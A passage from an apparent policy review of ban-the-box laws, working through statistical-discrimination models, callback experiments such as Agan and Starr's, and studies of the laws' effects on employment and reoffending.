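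People with records would then get jobs they couldn't have got before. This gives supporters of ban-the-box laws an economic version of the argument that rejection is harder after a meeting, and it applies even if the manager doesn't like the applicant. But the warehouse must have enough openings, because the manager will hire a better applicant if one is waiting for the same job.

The favorable result at high values of V can also disappear when interviews are limited. Suppose V is $50, people with records are again worth nothing, and the manager can interview only 100 of the 200 applicants. With records visible, a manager choosing at random from the 169 people without records would interview about 56 from the 6% group and 44 from the 25% group. With records hidden, an interview is worth an average of $47 in the first group and $37.50 in the second, so the manager gives all 100 interviews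 to the first group. Popular entry-level jobs probably resemble this case more than the one with unlimited interviews.

The cost of the delay also matters. If V is $45 and the process costs $30 per person, the manager interviews everyone. If waiting until after a conditional offer raises the cost to $35, the manager interviews no one in the 25% group, because each of those interviews is worth only $33.75. The strictest timing rules therefore make employers lose the most when they choose someone whose record they won't accept. With a short first phone call, the manager could afford to speak to nearly everyone and would be less tempted to guess.

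The example also assumes that applications reveal nothing relevant except race, but managers also see work history and education. Suppose only 5% of Black applicants with ten years of steady work have records. At a V of $36, interviewing one of them is worth $34.20 on average, so even a manager who discriminates statistically would interview them. The losses would fall mainly on Black applicants without records who have little on their résumés to reassure an employer, such as people looking for a first job.

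Finally, the manager has to know the true share of each group that has a record. If V is $50 and the manager wrongly believes that half of the 25% group have records, the manager will value an interview with someone in that group at $25 and refuse to hold it, although it is really worth $37.50. Telling the manager the correct share would solve the problem here, but not when V is $36, because then the manager discriminates based on the correct share.

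### Expectations that come true

The interview example treats the applicants' qualities as fixed, as Phelps did. In Arrow's model, workers decide whether to acquire skills, and employers must pay to find out whether someone is skilled. If employers expect few people in a group to be skilled, they offer its members lower wages for skilled work. Fewer members of the group then find training worthwhile, which confirms the employers' expectation.

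In *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, Coate and Loury (1993) developed this idea for employers that pay everyone the same for the same job but can discriminate over who gets the better job. Workers first decide whether to become qualified, perhaps by studying hard or learning good work habits. This is harder for some people than others, but the difficulty is distributed the same way in both groups. An employer then sees each worker's group and an imperfect signal of whether they are qualified, and sets a standard for each group. The employer gains from giving the better job to a qualified worker and loses from giving it to an unqualified one.

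A worker will pay to become qualified if the cost is less than the value of the better job multiplied by how much qualifying raises the chance of getting it. If the standard is so low that everyone meets it, or so high that no one does, qualifying doesn't change that chance, so few workers will do it.

A simple example with a pass-or-fail test shows how two opposite expectations can both be correct. Suppose 80% of qualified people and 20% of unqualified people pass the test, and the employer gains as much from a qualified hire as it loses from an unqualified one. In a group of 100 people, 10 are qualified whatever the employer does, and another 40 would become qualified if passing the test could get them hired.

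If the employer expects only 10 people to be qualified, it expects 8 of them to pass, along with 18 unqualified people. Hiring those who pass would lose money, so it hires nobody, and the other 40 people have no reason to qualify. If the employer expects 50 people to be qualified, it expects 40 of them to pass, along with only 10 unqualified people. It then hires those who pass, which gives the 40 people beyond the first 10 a reason to qualify.

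An employer could expect few Black workers but many white workers to be qualified, even if the two groups were identical to begin with. Accurate figures would then support its low opinion of Black workers, but that opinion would have helped produce the figures. Coate and Loury found that requiring employers to promote both groups at the same rate can end such a stereotype or make it worse. Employers that still expect few Black workers to be qualified may comply by lowering the standard for them, which weakens their incentive to qualify.

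### Four possible results of hiding a record

People can't undo a conviction, but they can still earn a forklift certificate, and they are more likely to do so if it might lead to a job. *Ban The Box?* (Patty and Penn, 2022) models this kind of decision. Its two groups are people with and without criminal records, so the model is about how employers treat records and does not include race.

The players are an employer and an applicant. The applicant first decides whether to take on the burden of becoming qualified, which they bear whether or not they get the job. The employer then sees an imperfect signal of whether the applicant is qualified, and also sees whether they have a record unless the law hides it, before deciding whether to hire. The employer wants to hire only qualified people, while every applicant wants the job. Hiding the record forces the employer to treat people with and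 without records alike when their signals are the same, which can change who finds it worthwhile to qualify.

Patty and Penn prove that hiding the record can help both sides, harm both, or help either at the other's expense. The table illustrates each result with invented numbers and the same 80% and 20% test. The employer does best to hire only those who pass if between 20% and 80% of the people it is considering are qualified, nobody if fewer are, and everyone if more are. In each case, 30% of applicants have a record. Each pair of numbers shows how many people per 100 are qualified, first if the test doesn't affect hiring and then if it does.

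| Result of hiding records | Qualified, no record | Qualified, with a record | Hiring with records visible | Hiring with records hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides gain | 40, 60 | 10, 50 | Tests people without records and refuses the rest | Tests everyone |
| Both sides lose | 25, 25 | 5, 5 | Tests people without records and refuses the rest | Refuses everyone |
| Applicants gain, employer loses | 40, 60 | 5, 10 | Tests people without records and refuses the rest | Tests everyone |
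| Employer gains, applicants lose | 85, 95 | 30, 40 | Hires everyone without a record and tests the rest | Tests everyone |

Both sides gain in the first case because the employer's low expectations of people with records had been keeping them unqualified. Once the employer can't single them out, it has to test everyone, and many people with records then qualify. The employer makes money on these new hires, and people without records do as well as before. The employer could have achieved the same result with records visible if it had expected more of people with records.

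In the second case, only 19% of all applicants are qualified, just under the 20% needed to make the test useful, so an employer that can't see records stops hiring. People without records lose their chance of a job, the employer loses the profit it made on them, and people with records are no better off.

In the third case, people with records gain at the employer's expense. The employer now tests them, but only 10 in 100 are qualified. Of those 10, 8 pass and get jobs, but so do 18 of the 90 who are unqualified, so the employer loses money on these hires overall.

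The last case is the most surprising because the employer benefits from knowing less. When records are visible, it hires everyone without one, since 85% of them are qualified anyway. The other 15% have no reason to become qualified because they will get the job regardless. When records are hidden, the employer relies on the test for everyone, which leads another 10 in 100 people without records to become qualified. For every 100 of these applicants, the employer used to hire 85 qualified and 15 unqualified people, and it now hires 76 qualified and 1 unqualified, which is better for the employer. But people without records lose a guaranteed job, and even the qualified ones fail the test one time in five. People with records gain nothing because they already faced the same test.

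The employer couldn't get this result by announcing that it would test everyone. As long as it could see who had no record, it would still profit from hiring those applicants even when they failed the test, and the applicants would know that. In the interview example, by contrast, the employer always did worse when records were hidden, because the applicants' behavior was fixed.

It is hard to tell which case describes a real job market, because that depends on how many people would train if they thought it would get them hired. An experiment that counts callbacks a few months after a law takes effect can detect guessing by employers, but would probably miss changes in how many applicants are qualified, because training takes time.

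### What to measure

A ban-the-box law can help members of a racial group who have criminal records and harm members who don't. Its net effect on the group's employment rate is the share with records multiplied by the rise in their employment rate, minus the share without records multiplied by the fall in theirs. Researchers need these quantities to judge whether the law helps the group overall, and Patty and Penn quote the economist Steven Raphael on this point.

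If 25% of a group have records, the group's employment rises only if the gain to those people is more than three times the loss to the others. For example, if a law raises employment by 6 percentage points among Black people with records and lowers it by 1 point among those without, the overall Black employment rate rises by 0.75 points. If the loss is 3 points instead, the overall rate falls by 0.75 points. The threshold is lower in parts of the labor market where more applicants have records. Where half of Black applicants have them, the gain only has to be larger than the loss.

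A study that looks only at the average for a racial group can miss most of what a law does. If a quarter of the group has records, and those people gain 6 points while the rest lose 2, the average stays the same even though the law has affected everyone. To measure both effects, researners need to know who has a record, as Agan and Starr did by randomly giving some of their fictitious applicants a conviction. They also need to follow real applicants past the first callback, because a manager may interview more people with records and still reject them all after the background check.

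## Effects on callbacks and the racial gap

### What a record costs an applicant

Researchers can measure how much a criminal record hurts an applicant's chances by sending employers pairs of applicants who differ in little else. For *The Mark of a Criminal Record*, Pager (2003) sent two pairs of college students, one pair white and one Black, to apply in person for entry-level jobs at 350 employers in the Milwaukee area. One man in each pair said he had served 18 months in prison for a cocaine felony, and the partners swapped that role every week so that personal differences would even out.

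White testers got callbacks 34% of the time without a criminal record and 17% of the time with one. Black testers got callbacks 14% of the time without a record, and having one reduced that rate by almost two-thirds. The difference between the races in the proportional effect of a record was not statistically significant. Wisconsin already had a use rule that allowed employers to consider only convictions closely related to the job, but it evidently didn't prevent these reductions in callbacks.

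About three-quarters of the employers asked about convictions on the application form, so most could see when a Black tester had none. Black testers without a record were still called back no more often than white testers who presented themselves as just out of prison. The racial comparison is less reliable than the comparison within each pair, because the Black and white pairs applied to different employers and there were only four testers. But the result is a reason not to assume that a visibly clean record protects Black applicants.

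Some employers seemed to suspect the Black testers of having criminal records anyway. On three occasions someone asked a Black tester about his criminal history before he had handed in his application, which never happened to a white tester. Pager recognized that hiding records might encourage such guessing, but thought the benefits might still be greater.

In *The Effect of Criminal Records on Access to Employment*, Agan and Starr (2017) report on employers in New Jersey and New York City that still asked about records in 2015, just before ban-the-box laws took effect. These employers called back 13.6% of fictitious applicants without a record and 8.5% of those with a single minor felony from about two years earlier. Their final estimate, which also includes the few employers that kept asking afterward, is that applicants without a record received 63% more callbacks than those with one.

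Employers treated applicants with drug and property convictions almost identically, even though shop and restaurant managers have an obvious reason to worry more about theft. This suggests that many managers reacted to the ticked box without considering what the conviction meant for the job.

Only 36% of the applications sent before the laws took effect asked about criminal records. *The Edge of Stigma*, whose fieldwork took place in 2007 and 2008, found that 80% of employers asked. Agan and Starr suspect that the ban-the-box campaign had already persuaded some national chains to drop the question everywhere.

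### The experiment in New Jersey and New York City

Agan and Starr used the employers that had never asked about criminal records as a comparison group to test the effects of the laws. *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (Agan and Starr 2018) reports the final results of the experiment, which involved about 15,000 fictitious online applications. The applicants were men of about 21 or 22 looking for entry-level work, mostly at restaurant and retail chains.

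Each store received up to four applications. One Black and one white applicant applied in the months before the law took effect, and another such pair applied afterwards. The researchers gave each applicant a 50% chance of having each of three traits: a felony conviction, a high school equivalency certificate instead of a diploma, and a one-year gap between jobs. They counted as a callback any phone message or email within eight weeks that asked the applicant to get in touch or come for an interview.

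Only the applicant's name indicated race. Agan and Starr chose first and last names from New Jersey birth records. In those records, 97% of people with both names from the "Black" list were Black, and 92% of those with both names from the "white" list were white.

The researchers could randomize everything about the applicants but not which employers had to remove the box, so they made three comparisons, a method called triple differences. The raw numbers below come from their 2016 draft.

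1. They compared Black and white applicants at the employers that would have to remove the box. Before the law, white applicants' callback rate was 0.8 percentage points higher.
2. They made the same comparison at those employers after the law. The white advantage had grown to 4.0 points, an increase of 3.2. But something else might have changed in those months, such as the season or the supply of workers.
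3. They looked at employers whose applications the law didn't change, mostly because they had never had the box. The white advantage there shrank by about half a point over the same period. Subtracting that change leaves an increase of 3.7 points attributable to the law.

*Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network specializing in randomized trials, gives the final rates. Before the law, employers whose applications had the box called back 10.7% of Black applicants. The rate for white applicants was 0.8 percentage points higher, a 7% advantage that could easily have been chance. After the law took effect, these employers called back 10.4% of Black applicants, and the rate for white applicants was 4.4 points higher, a 43% advantage.

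The method assumes that, without the law, the racial gap would have changed by the same amount at both kinds of employer. Agan and Starr had no earlier data to check this, but they give a good reason to believe it. A chain's head office usually decides what the application form asks, while a local manager decides whom to call. The law's proportional effect also looked similar in New Jersey, where the season changed from winter to early summer, and in New York City, where it changed from summer to winter.

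The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. In the draft, the estimated increase was 3.6 to 4.1 points, and the probability of seeing a difference that large by chance was about 4%. For an estimate of 4 points, that implies a 95% interval from just above zero to nearly 8 points. The separate results for New Jersey and New York City are too imprecise to rely on.

### Who gained and who lost

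The gap widened because white applicants gained callbacks and Black applicants lost them. The table uses the draft's raw rates for all affected employers. After the law, applicants of the same race have the same rate with or without a record, because employers could no longer tell who had one. The last column subtracts 1.3 points from each change because callbacks rose by that much at the unaffected employers.

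| Applicants | Callbacks before (%) | Callbacks after (%) | Change beyond the general rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, with a record | 8.8 | 15.0 | +4.9 |
| White, no record | 13.8 | 15.0 | −0.1 |
| Black, with a record | 8.4 | 11.0 | +1.3 |
| Black, no record | 12.7 | 11.0 | −3.0 |

Employers seem to have treated white applicants as if none of them had a record, so white men with convictions gained most and white men without them lost nothing. Black men with convictions gained a little, while those without could no longer show that they had no record. Statistical discrimination theory predicts this pattern, though the four-way breakdown is rougher than the main estimate because it adjusts only for the general rise in callbacks.

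Half of the fictitious applicants had records, a higher share than in most real applicant pools. To estimate the effect on real applicants, Agan and Starr used a national survey of young people. Among men aged 18 to 25 without a college degree, 29.4% of Black men and 24.7% of white men reported a conviction. At those conviction rates, the changes in the table would lower the overall callback rate for Black men by 1.7 percentage points and raise it for white men by 1.1 points.

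Black men as a group would come out ahead only if about 70% of the Black applicants had records. In a policy brief, Agan and Starr call the laws "counterproductive" as a way to reduce racial disparity in employment. They accept that legislators might still want the laws in order to help people with records, whatever their race.

### Whether employers guessed accurately

Young Black and white men with similar education have fairly similar conviction rates, so race should have been a weak predictor of a criminal record for these employers. If an employer that can't see records scales the usual 5.2-point callback penalty by an applicant's probability of having a record, a 4.7-point difference in that probability between Black and white applicants would widen the racial gap by about a quarter of a point. The gap actually widened by about 3.6 points.

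That doesn't prove the employers were mistaken, because a manager with far more applicants than interviews might reasonably use even a small difference to choose between them, as in the warehouse example. But such a manager should then have paid much more attention to the equivalency certificate. In the same survey, 43% of young men with a certificate had a conviction by age 25, compared with 18% of those with a diploma. That gap is more than five times the one between Black and white men.

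Employers hardly reacted to whether an applicant had a GED, and removing the box didn't significantly change that. They relied instead on race, which predicts a criminal record less well and which the law forbids them to use. Agan and Starr conclude that employers had "exaggerated impressions" of how much conviction rates differ by race.

The result for the one-year employment gap is less informative. Removing the box seemed to increase the penalty for a gap by around 2.5 points, as the theory predicts, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. A gap is also a weak sign of a conviction because 27% of people convicted of felonies in state courts receive no jail or prison time, and many others serve only a few months.

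Prejudice might explain part of the pattern, but it doesn't readily explain why Black applicants without records lost callbacks when the box was removed, or why employers with the box showed almost no racial gap. If some managers reject all Black applicants and, when they can, everyone with a record, hiding records would help only white people with convictions. These managers would also have favored white applicants while the box was still there.

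### Neighborhoods and other cities

Agan and Starr (2024) reanalyzed the same applications in *Employers' Neighborhoods and Racial Discrimination* and found that the increase in the racial gap came entirely from employers in neighborhoods with few Black residents. They suggest that managers there are more likely to stereotype Black applicants as criminals. If so, the same law could do considerable harm in a mostly white suburb but very little in a city with many Black neighborhoods.

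Discrimination varied by neighborhood even when employers could see criminal records, so assumptions about crime explain only part of it. In the simplest estimate, white applicants had an advantage of 3.4 points in neighborhoods with no Black residents, and Black applicants had an advantage of 2.7 points in entirely Black ones. White applicants still had an advantage overall because most of the jobs were in neighborhoods with few Black residents. The pattern held across branches of the same chain, so head offices are unlikely to explain it. But a neighborhood's racial makeup can't be randomly assigned, and something else about these neighborhoods may influence managers.

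An experiment published in 2019 reached a more favorable conclusion about ban-the-box laws. In it, fictitious applicants with criminal records applied for food-service jobs in Chicago, where the law bars private employers from using the box, and in Dallas, where it does not. The design is simpler than Agan and Starr's because it compares two cities instead of the same employers before and after a law. Any other difference between Chicago and Dallas, such as how badly restaurants needed staff, could look like an effect of the law.

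Callback rates and racial gaps can differ widely even between neighboring places. Over both periods of Agan and Starr's experiment, employers called back 14.7% of applicants in New Jersey and 9.4% in New York City. White applicants received about 37% more callbacks than Black applicants in New Jersey but only 8% more in the city. Someone comparing the two places at a single point in time might credit or blame a law for differences that existed before it.

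Both experiments included applicants with criminal records, and both found that ban-the-box laws help these applicants at the callback stage. Only Agan and Starr's experiment also included applicants without records, so it is the better evidence on the racial gap.

### What callbacks leave out

Employers in Agan and Starr's experiment screened out nearly 90% of applicants at the callback stage, so it matters a great deal who gets through. But a callback doesn't guarantee a job, which makes the gains from a ban-the-box law less certain than the losses. A Black man who loses a callback because of his name has lost his chance at that job, while a white man with a conviction who gains one may still be rejected after a background check. Callback studies are therefore likely to overstate the gains to people with records more than the losses to others.

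Names can also suggest social class. Agan and Starr limited this problem by choosing white names below the white median for mothers' education and by giving employers plenty of other information, including each applicant's neighborhood and work history. Some class difference remained between the names, though it was about as large as the actual difference between Black and white families. Even if employers guessed at convictions from class as well as race, Black applicants were still harmed.

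The more serious problem is that many real applicants don't have such distinctive names. In the birth records, 47% of Black children had a racially distinctive first name and 36% had a racially distinctive last name. A manager reading a real application may be less sure of the applicant's race, which would make the effect smaller. But a real applicant's address or high school may suggest their race even when the name doesn't, whereas the researchers chose neighborhoods and schools that wouldn't.

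The experiment also covers only the first few months after each law took effect. Managers might later learn that most Black applicants pass the background check and correct their assumptions, but a manager who stops calling Black applicants will see few of their results, so the mistake could last. The applicants were all young men applying mostly to chains, and the results may not hold for women, older workers or small businesses.

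Employers whose forms had never asked about records are an imperfect comparison group, because ban-the-box laws also stopped them from asking in a first interview. If that made them more wary of Black applicants too, the experiment underestimates the harm. A law could also change who applies, for example by encouraging more people with records to compete for the same jobs. But that competition could explain the wider racial gap only if it made employers treat Black applicants worse than identical white ones, which would still be racial discrimination.

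### Enforcing the ban on racial discrimination

Rejecting a Black applicant because he might have a record was already illegal, so one reply to these findings is that governments should enforce discrimination law and keep ban-the-box laws. Agan and Starr agree that hiding records wouldn't widen the racial gap if employers obeyed Title VII. But they doubt that governments can get employers to obey it, and in their policy brief they describe better enforcement as "a difficult task historically".

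A rejected applicant would struggle to prove discrimination even where an experiment with thousands of applications has demonstrated it across a market, because someone who sues has to prove it in one decision. After the law, about 89 of every 100 Black applicants to the affected employers received no callback. If all 100 had been white, about four more would have received one, but nobody can tell which four. An employer can also point to many other differences between any two real candidates.

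Winning a discrimination case may not be worth much either, because a missed callback for a minimum-wage job is hard to value. Agan and Starr cite reviews of field experiments in the United States and abroad that found no decline in hiring discrimination over several decades, despite laws against it.

Delaying record checks until after a conditional offer helps applicants see when they lost a job because of their record. But it may also encourage managers to skip Black applicants at the start of hiring, where discrimination is hardest to detect.

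New York City's enforcement might be worth learning from, since the city's overall racial gap was much smaller than New Jersey's. Nothing Agan and Starr measured fully explains the difference, but they suggest that if a policy is responsible, other places might be able to copy it.

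## Effects on employment and reoffending

Besides measuring callbacks, researchers want to know whether ban-the-box laws help people with records get jobs, and whether young Black and Hispanic men without records lose jobs as a result. The two questions are hard to study with the same data because the government's large employment surveys don't record convictions, and datasets that include convictions usually cover only people who have them.

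### Jobs for people with records

The most detailed evidence on people with criminal records comes from Seattle, where a law covering public and private employers took effect in November 2013. It barred employers from asking about records until after an initial screening and required a "legitimate business reason" for rejecting someone because of a record. Rose (2021), in *Does Banning the Box Help Ex-Offenders Get Jobs?*, linked the criminal records of about 300,000 people in Washington State to the quarterly earnings their employers reported to the unemployment insurance system.

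A first conviction was followed by a large loss of earnings, which the law could potentially reduce. Three years after the conviction, people earned about 30% less than they had three years before the offense, and time in prison didn't explain the drop.

Rose had no data on where people applied for work, so he estimated the law's effect in three ways, each assuming the law covered a different group of people. The ranges are approximate 95% intervals calculated from his standard errors.

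1. He compared King County, which contains Seattle, with two neighboring counties and with Spokane, on the other side of the state. The number of people with records who had jobs followed much the same path in all four, before and after the law.
2. He compared 19,399 people leaving prison for King County with people leaving prison for the two neighboring counties. In the year after the law took effect, the share with any earnings rose by 0.2 percentage points more in King County (−0.6 to 1.0).
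3. He compared 6,938 people who reported to probation offices in Seattle with people on probation in other cities. The share with any earnings rose by 0.6 points more in Seattle (−1.6 to 2.8).

None of the three methods showed a consistent gain in employment, and the estimates depended on the comparison used. Compared with Spokane alone, employment among people released from prison to King County seemed to rise by 2.1 points, but the two places were already following different trends before the law. The same comparison showed a fall of 1.5 points among people on probation.

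The estimates could still understate the law's effect, because many people who leave prison for King County never apply for a job in Seattle. Rose calculates that they miss at most about half of the effect, so the true effect would still be very small. But his correction treats every job in the county as covered by the law, and only about 43% of those jobs were in the city, so people who applied to Seattle employers could have seen a modest gain. Among young Black men leaving prison, employment seemed to rise by 2 to 4 percentage points, though the estimate was imprecise and their total earnings did not appear to increase.

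### Why the Seattle law changed so little

One explanation is that employers ran their checks later and rejected the same people. Rose thinks it more likely that people with records already know which employers will refuse them and don't apply there. He cites a survey of 507 firms in which 48% asked about convictions on the application form, but 59% said they disqualified no more than 5% of applicants because of a conviction. After a first conviction, people also moved out of retail and health care and into food service and waste services. That shift could mean either that people stopped applying to shops or that shops kept turning them down.

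Weiss and colleagues (2025) followed applicants to one large employer through each stage of hiring and found that ban-the-box had not made people with records more likely to receive an offer or pass the final check. One employer can't represent the whole market, but critics of rules that only change when employers can ask about records would expect this result.

Rose's explanation also suggests how a law could harm people without records while doing nothing for those who have them. Suppose a shop is known never to hire anyone with a conviction, so nobody with a conviction applies. All of its Black applicants then have clean records, and the manager can see this while the box is on the form. Once the box is gone, a manager who believes that a quarter of Black applicants have convictions may start avoiding Black applicants, even though none of the people applying to the shop has a record.

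A record may also be only one of several obstacles. Three years before their first felony conviction, the people in Rose's data earned about $900 a month on average, and only 25% to 30% earned more than a full-time minimum wage. Rose concludes that job training, mental health treatment, education or erasing records might help more, but later research on sealing gives little support to the idea of erasing records.

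### Less and more favorable results

Jackson and Zhao (2017) studied the 2010 reform in Massachusetts by comparing people who already had a record with people who would acquire one later. According to Rose, they found that the reform lowered employment among people with records by 2.4 percentage points and their quarterly earnings by $300.

It is not obvious why hiding a record would make someone less likely to work. Jackson and Zhao suggest that people with records began holding out for better jobs and mostly failed to get them. Sherrard (2022), in *Essays in the Economics of Crime*, notes that employment fell most in the industries that had been most willing to hire people with records, which fits this account. But Rose points out that the gap between the two groups appears to have been widening before the law, so some of the decline may have another cause.

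Craigie (2020) found that ban-the-box laws increased employment among people with convictions, but only in government jobs. The study used a national survey that has followed the same young people since 1997 and includes questions about their convictions. Sherrard reports that the estimates imply the laws raised the probability that someone with a conviction works in the public sector by around 30%. If 5 in every 100 people with convictions had such jobs before, 6 or 7 would afterward. Some of them may have left private jobs, so total employment may have risen by less.

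The survey includes relatively few people with convictions, and some respondents may not disclose theirs. *Do Ban the Box Laws Increase Crime?* (Sabia, Mackay and colleagues, 2018) adds that trends in public employment may already have differed in places that later passed ban-the-box laws. Craigie found no sign that public employers had begun to stereotype Black applicants, but told the Collateral Consequences Resource Center that "the evidence is mixed" once private jobs are included (*New national study finds ban-the-box policies generally effective*).

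Shoag and Veuger (2021) had no data on individuals' criminal records, so they compared employment in high-crime and low-crime neighborhoods of places that adopted ban-the-box laws, reasoning that more people in high-crime neighborhoods have records. *Testing Common Causality of Covariates* (2026) gives their estimate as a rise in employment of up to 4% in the high-crime neighborhoods.

The main weakness of this approach is that neighborhoods change. Shoag and Veuger classified them using crime figures from around 2000 or earlier, often more than a decade before the law. If better-educated people later moved into a cheap neighborhood near downtown, its employment rate would rise even if nobody with a record found work. Sherrard notes that the analysis doesn't adjust for residents' age or race, an adjustment that would have accounted for some of this change. Rose's court files identify people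 with records much more reliably than an address or a survey answer, so his result for Seattle deserves more weight, although it covers only one city.

### Jobs for young Black and Hispanic men

The best-known evidence of harm comes from the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly survey the government uses to calculate the unemployment rate. In *The unintended consequences of “ban the box”*, Doleac and Hansen (2018) used it to compare changes in employment where ban-the-box laws took effect between 2004 and 2014 with changes in places that had no law at the time. They focused on men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree, the group most likely to have been in prison recently.

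After a law took effect, employment was 3.4 percentage points (about 5%) lower among the Black men in this group. It was 2.3 points (about 3%) lower among the Hispanic men, though the evidence for that drop is weaker. The CPS doesn't identify people with records, so these are net effects for each group, combining men with and without records.

Several details suggest that employers were guessing who had a record. The losses were smaller where Black or Hispanic people made up more of the population, perhaps because employers there would find it hard to avoid the whole group. They were larger when national unemployment was high and employers had more applicants to choose from. Older Black men without degrees became more likely to work, which is hard to explain if employers simply disliked Black workers. White men also became more likely to work where the laws covered private firms.

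The size of the estimate is harder to believe. If 30% of these young Black men have a conviction and the laws didn't affect those men's employment, employment among the other 70% would have to fall by almost 5 points for the group's employment to fall by 3.4 points. Yet Sabia and colleagues count only 20 laws covering private employers among the 111 that took effect in those years. The rest mostly applied to government jobs, which are a minority of all jobs.

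Doleac and Hansen reply, as quoted by Sabia and colleagues, that the campaigns behind these laws also persuaded private companies such as Walmart and Target to remove the box voluntarily. This may well have spread the effect beyond government. But a chain that changes its form nationwide also changes it in places without a law, so this can't easily explain a difference between those places and places with one. For voluntary removal to explain the difference, local employers would have to have followed their own governments' example.

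### Corrections and later data

Burton and Wasser (2025), in *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, checked Doleac and Hansen's list of laws and found some miscoded. After correcting the list, they still got a similar result from the Current Population Survey (CPS). But when they ran the analysis on the American Community Survey (ACS), a much larger government survey, they detected no effect on employment. The difference between the two surveys' results was statistically significant, so it is unlikely that one estimate merely fell just short of significance.

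Kaestner and Wang (2024), in *Ban-the-Box Laws*, also used the CPS but extended the period to 2019. The later years matter because almost no laws covered private employers before 2010, but by 2019 such laws covered about 26% of men aged 25 to 34 without a four-year degree. Over the whole period, Kaestner and Wang found no statistically significant effect on young Black, white or Hispanic men.

That overall result combines opposite effects for young Black men in two periods. Kaestner and Wang found a fall in employment of 3 to 4 percentage points up to 2014, much like Doleac and Hansen's estimate, but a rise of about 2 points from 2014 to 2019. One possible reason is that unemployment was lower in the later years, so employers had less freedom to turn people away. That would fit Doleac and Hansen's finding that the harm is greatest when jobs are scarce.

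Kaestner and Wang suspect instead that the early result may be spurious. When they separated the laws by type, the fall before 2014 came mainly from laws that covered only state government workers. These laws directly affect a small fraction of jobs, so they should have done the least harm. They also found that laws covering public employers did not change how many young Black men worked in the public sector, where any effect should have been easiest to see.

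One exception to their null results is that employment among young Hispanic men without degrees was about 4% lower where laws covered all state and local government jobs. Researchers should expect an occasional result like this by chance when they test several kinds of law on several groups, so it is not strong evidence of harm.

### Why the surveys disagree

Doleac and Hansen preferred the CPS partly because the ACS changed its employment question in 2008, which makes answers before and after that year hard to compare. With only ACS data from 2008 onward, they still found a significant fall in employment for young Black men, but they used the original list of laws. After correcting the list, Burton and Wasser found no detectable effect in the ACS.

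The surveys also differ in frequency. The CPS is monthly, so researchers can match employment more closely to the date a law took effect. If a law starts in October, annual data may mix nine months without it and three with it. Burton and Wasser found only limited evidence that the difference in frequency explains the disagreement, and no evidence that the mix of people or the survey weights do.

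Sample size may be more important. Kaestner and Wang's sample contains 86,212 observations of Black men aged 25 to 34 over almost 16 years. That is about 456 a month nationwide, or an average of nine per state. The CPS also interviews the same person up to eight times, so the number of different men is much lower. With so few people in each place, a few layoffs could change the result, depending on when they happened. The ACS is better able to detect an effect as large as the one in the CPS, so the lack of such an effect in the ACS is evidence against the CPS estimate.

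Another problem in all the national studies is that researchers often know only a person's metropolitan area, so they treat everyone there as covered. For instance, when Baltimore removed the box from applications for city jobs in 2007, Kaestner and Wang counted the whole Baltimore area as having a law for local government workers. Counting people the law doesn't cover pulls the estimates toward zero, which could hide an effect in either survey.

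Agan and Starr's callback results could still be right. At realistic conviction rates, their figures imply that young Black men would lose about one callback in seven at the affected employers. A man in this group might have to send a few more applications to find work, but still be employed when the survey interviewer calls. So the laws could cause real discrimination without lowering employment by anywhere near 3.4 points.

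### Whether work prevents reoffending

Supporters of ban-the-box laws often argue that the laws will reduce crime because employment reduces crime. In a fact sheet cited by Granik and Kulow, the National Employment Law Project reports that nearly twice as many people with jobs as without them had avoided rearrest two years after release. That comparison probably exaggerates the effect of having a job, because the people who find work may already have been more settled.

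Studies of local labor markets avoid much of this problem, because a person leaving prison has little control over whether a factory nearby is hiring. Sabia and colleagues describe two. Schnepel (2018) followed 1.7 million people released from California prisons between 1993 and 2008 and found that fewer reoffended when there were more construction and manufacturing jobs. Yang (2017) studied more than 4 million people in 43 states and found that they were less likely to reoffend where wages for low-skilled work were higher.

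But giving people jobs directly has been less successful. According to EconoFact's *The Effects of ‘Ban the Box’ on the Employment of Black Men*, experiments that offered transitional jobs to people just out of prison generally found no reduction in reoffending, except among men over 27 in one experiment. The quality of the job may matter, since transitional jobs are temporary, while construction and manufacturing jobs often pay fairly well.

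This research gives reason to expect ban-the-box laws to reduce reoffending only if they lead to more or better work for people with records, and Rose did not find that they did in Seattle. The laws also don't create construction jobs or raise wages. At best they change who gets a job, and the applicant who would otherwise have been hired may be out of work instead.

### Hawaii and Massachusetts

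The most optimistic direct estimate comes from Honolulu. *The Effect of Hawaii's Ban The Box Law on Repeat Offending* (D'Alessio, Stolzenberg and Flexon, 2015) compared people facing felony charges there before and after the state's 1998 law, and found that defendants were 57% less likely to have a prior conviction afterwards. *Minor tweak to job applications could reduce crime, researchers find* (FIU News, 2014), published by the researchers' university, presented this as evidence that the law "actually did reduce repeat offending".

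The figure describes the people in court, not the rate at which people with records reoffend. Suppose prosecutors charged 100 people who had a prior conviction and 100 who didn't in the year before the law. The next year, they charged 100 people who had one and 200 who didn't. The share with a prior conviction would fall from 50% to 33%, even though the same number of people had reoffended. A new drug problem or a change in police priorities could have this effect.

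Sabia and colleagues make the related criticism that comparing Honolulu before and after 1998 can't separate the law's effect from that of anything else that changed at the time. Similar data from a city without such a law would have helped. Even if repeat offending did fall, a city that only removed the tick box couldn't expect the same result, because Hawaii's law does much more than that.

The other study of a single state's reform has a similar difficulty. Sherrard reports that Jackson and Zhao found a slight fall in reoffending over five years in Massachusetts. According to *Does Changing Employers’ Access to Criminal Histories Affect Ex-Offenders’ Recidivism?*, the state removed the box in November 2010 and changed access to its criminal-record database in May 2012. Higher employment is unlikely to explain the fall in reoffending, since Jackson and Zhao also found that employment among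 people with records went down.

### Returns to prison nationwide

Sherrard's dissertation has the broadest evidence on reoffending. It uses 6.6 million records of people who left state prisons outside California between 2000 and 2016 and tracks whether they returned to prison within a year. Sherrard compared people released into local labor markets with and without ban-the-box laws, before and after the laws took effect, and adjusted for unemployment, the minimum wage and individual characteristics such as age and type of offense.

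Overall, the laws had no detectable effect on returns to prison. The 95% interval runs from a 5.3% reduction to a 3.5% increase, so a nationwide benefit as large as the Honolulu estimate is very unlikely.

The results differed by race. Black people released where a law was in force were 1.34 percentage points more likely to return within a year, an increase of about 7%. For Black people aged 24 or younger, the increase was 2.45 points, or 11%. The laws had no detectable effect on white people overall, but white people aged 35 or older were 0.66 points less likely to return, a decrease of about 4%.

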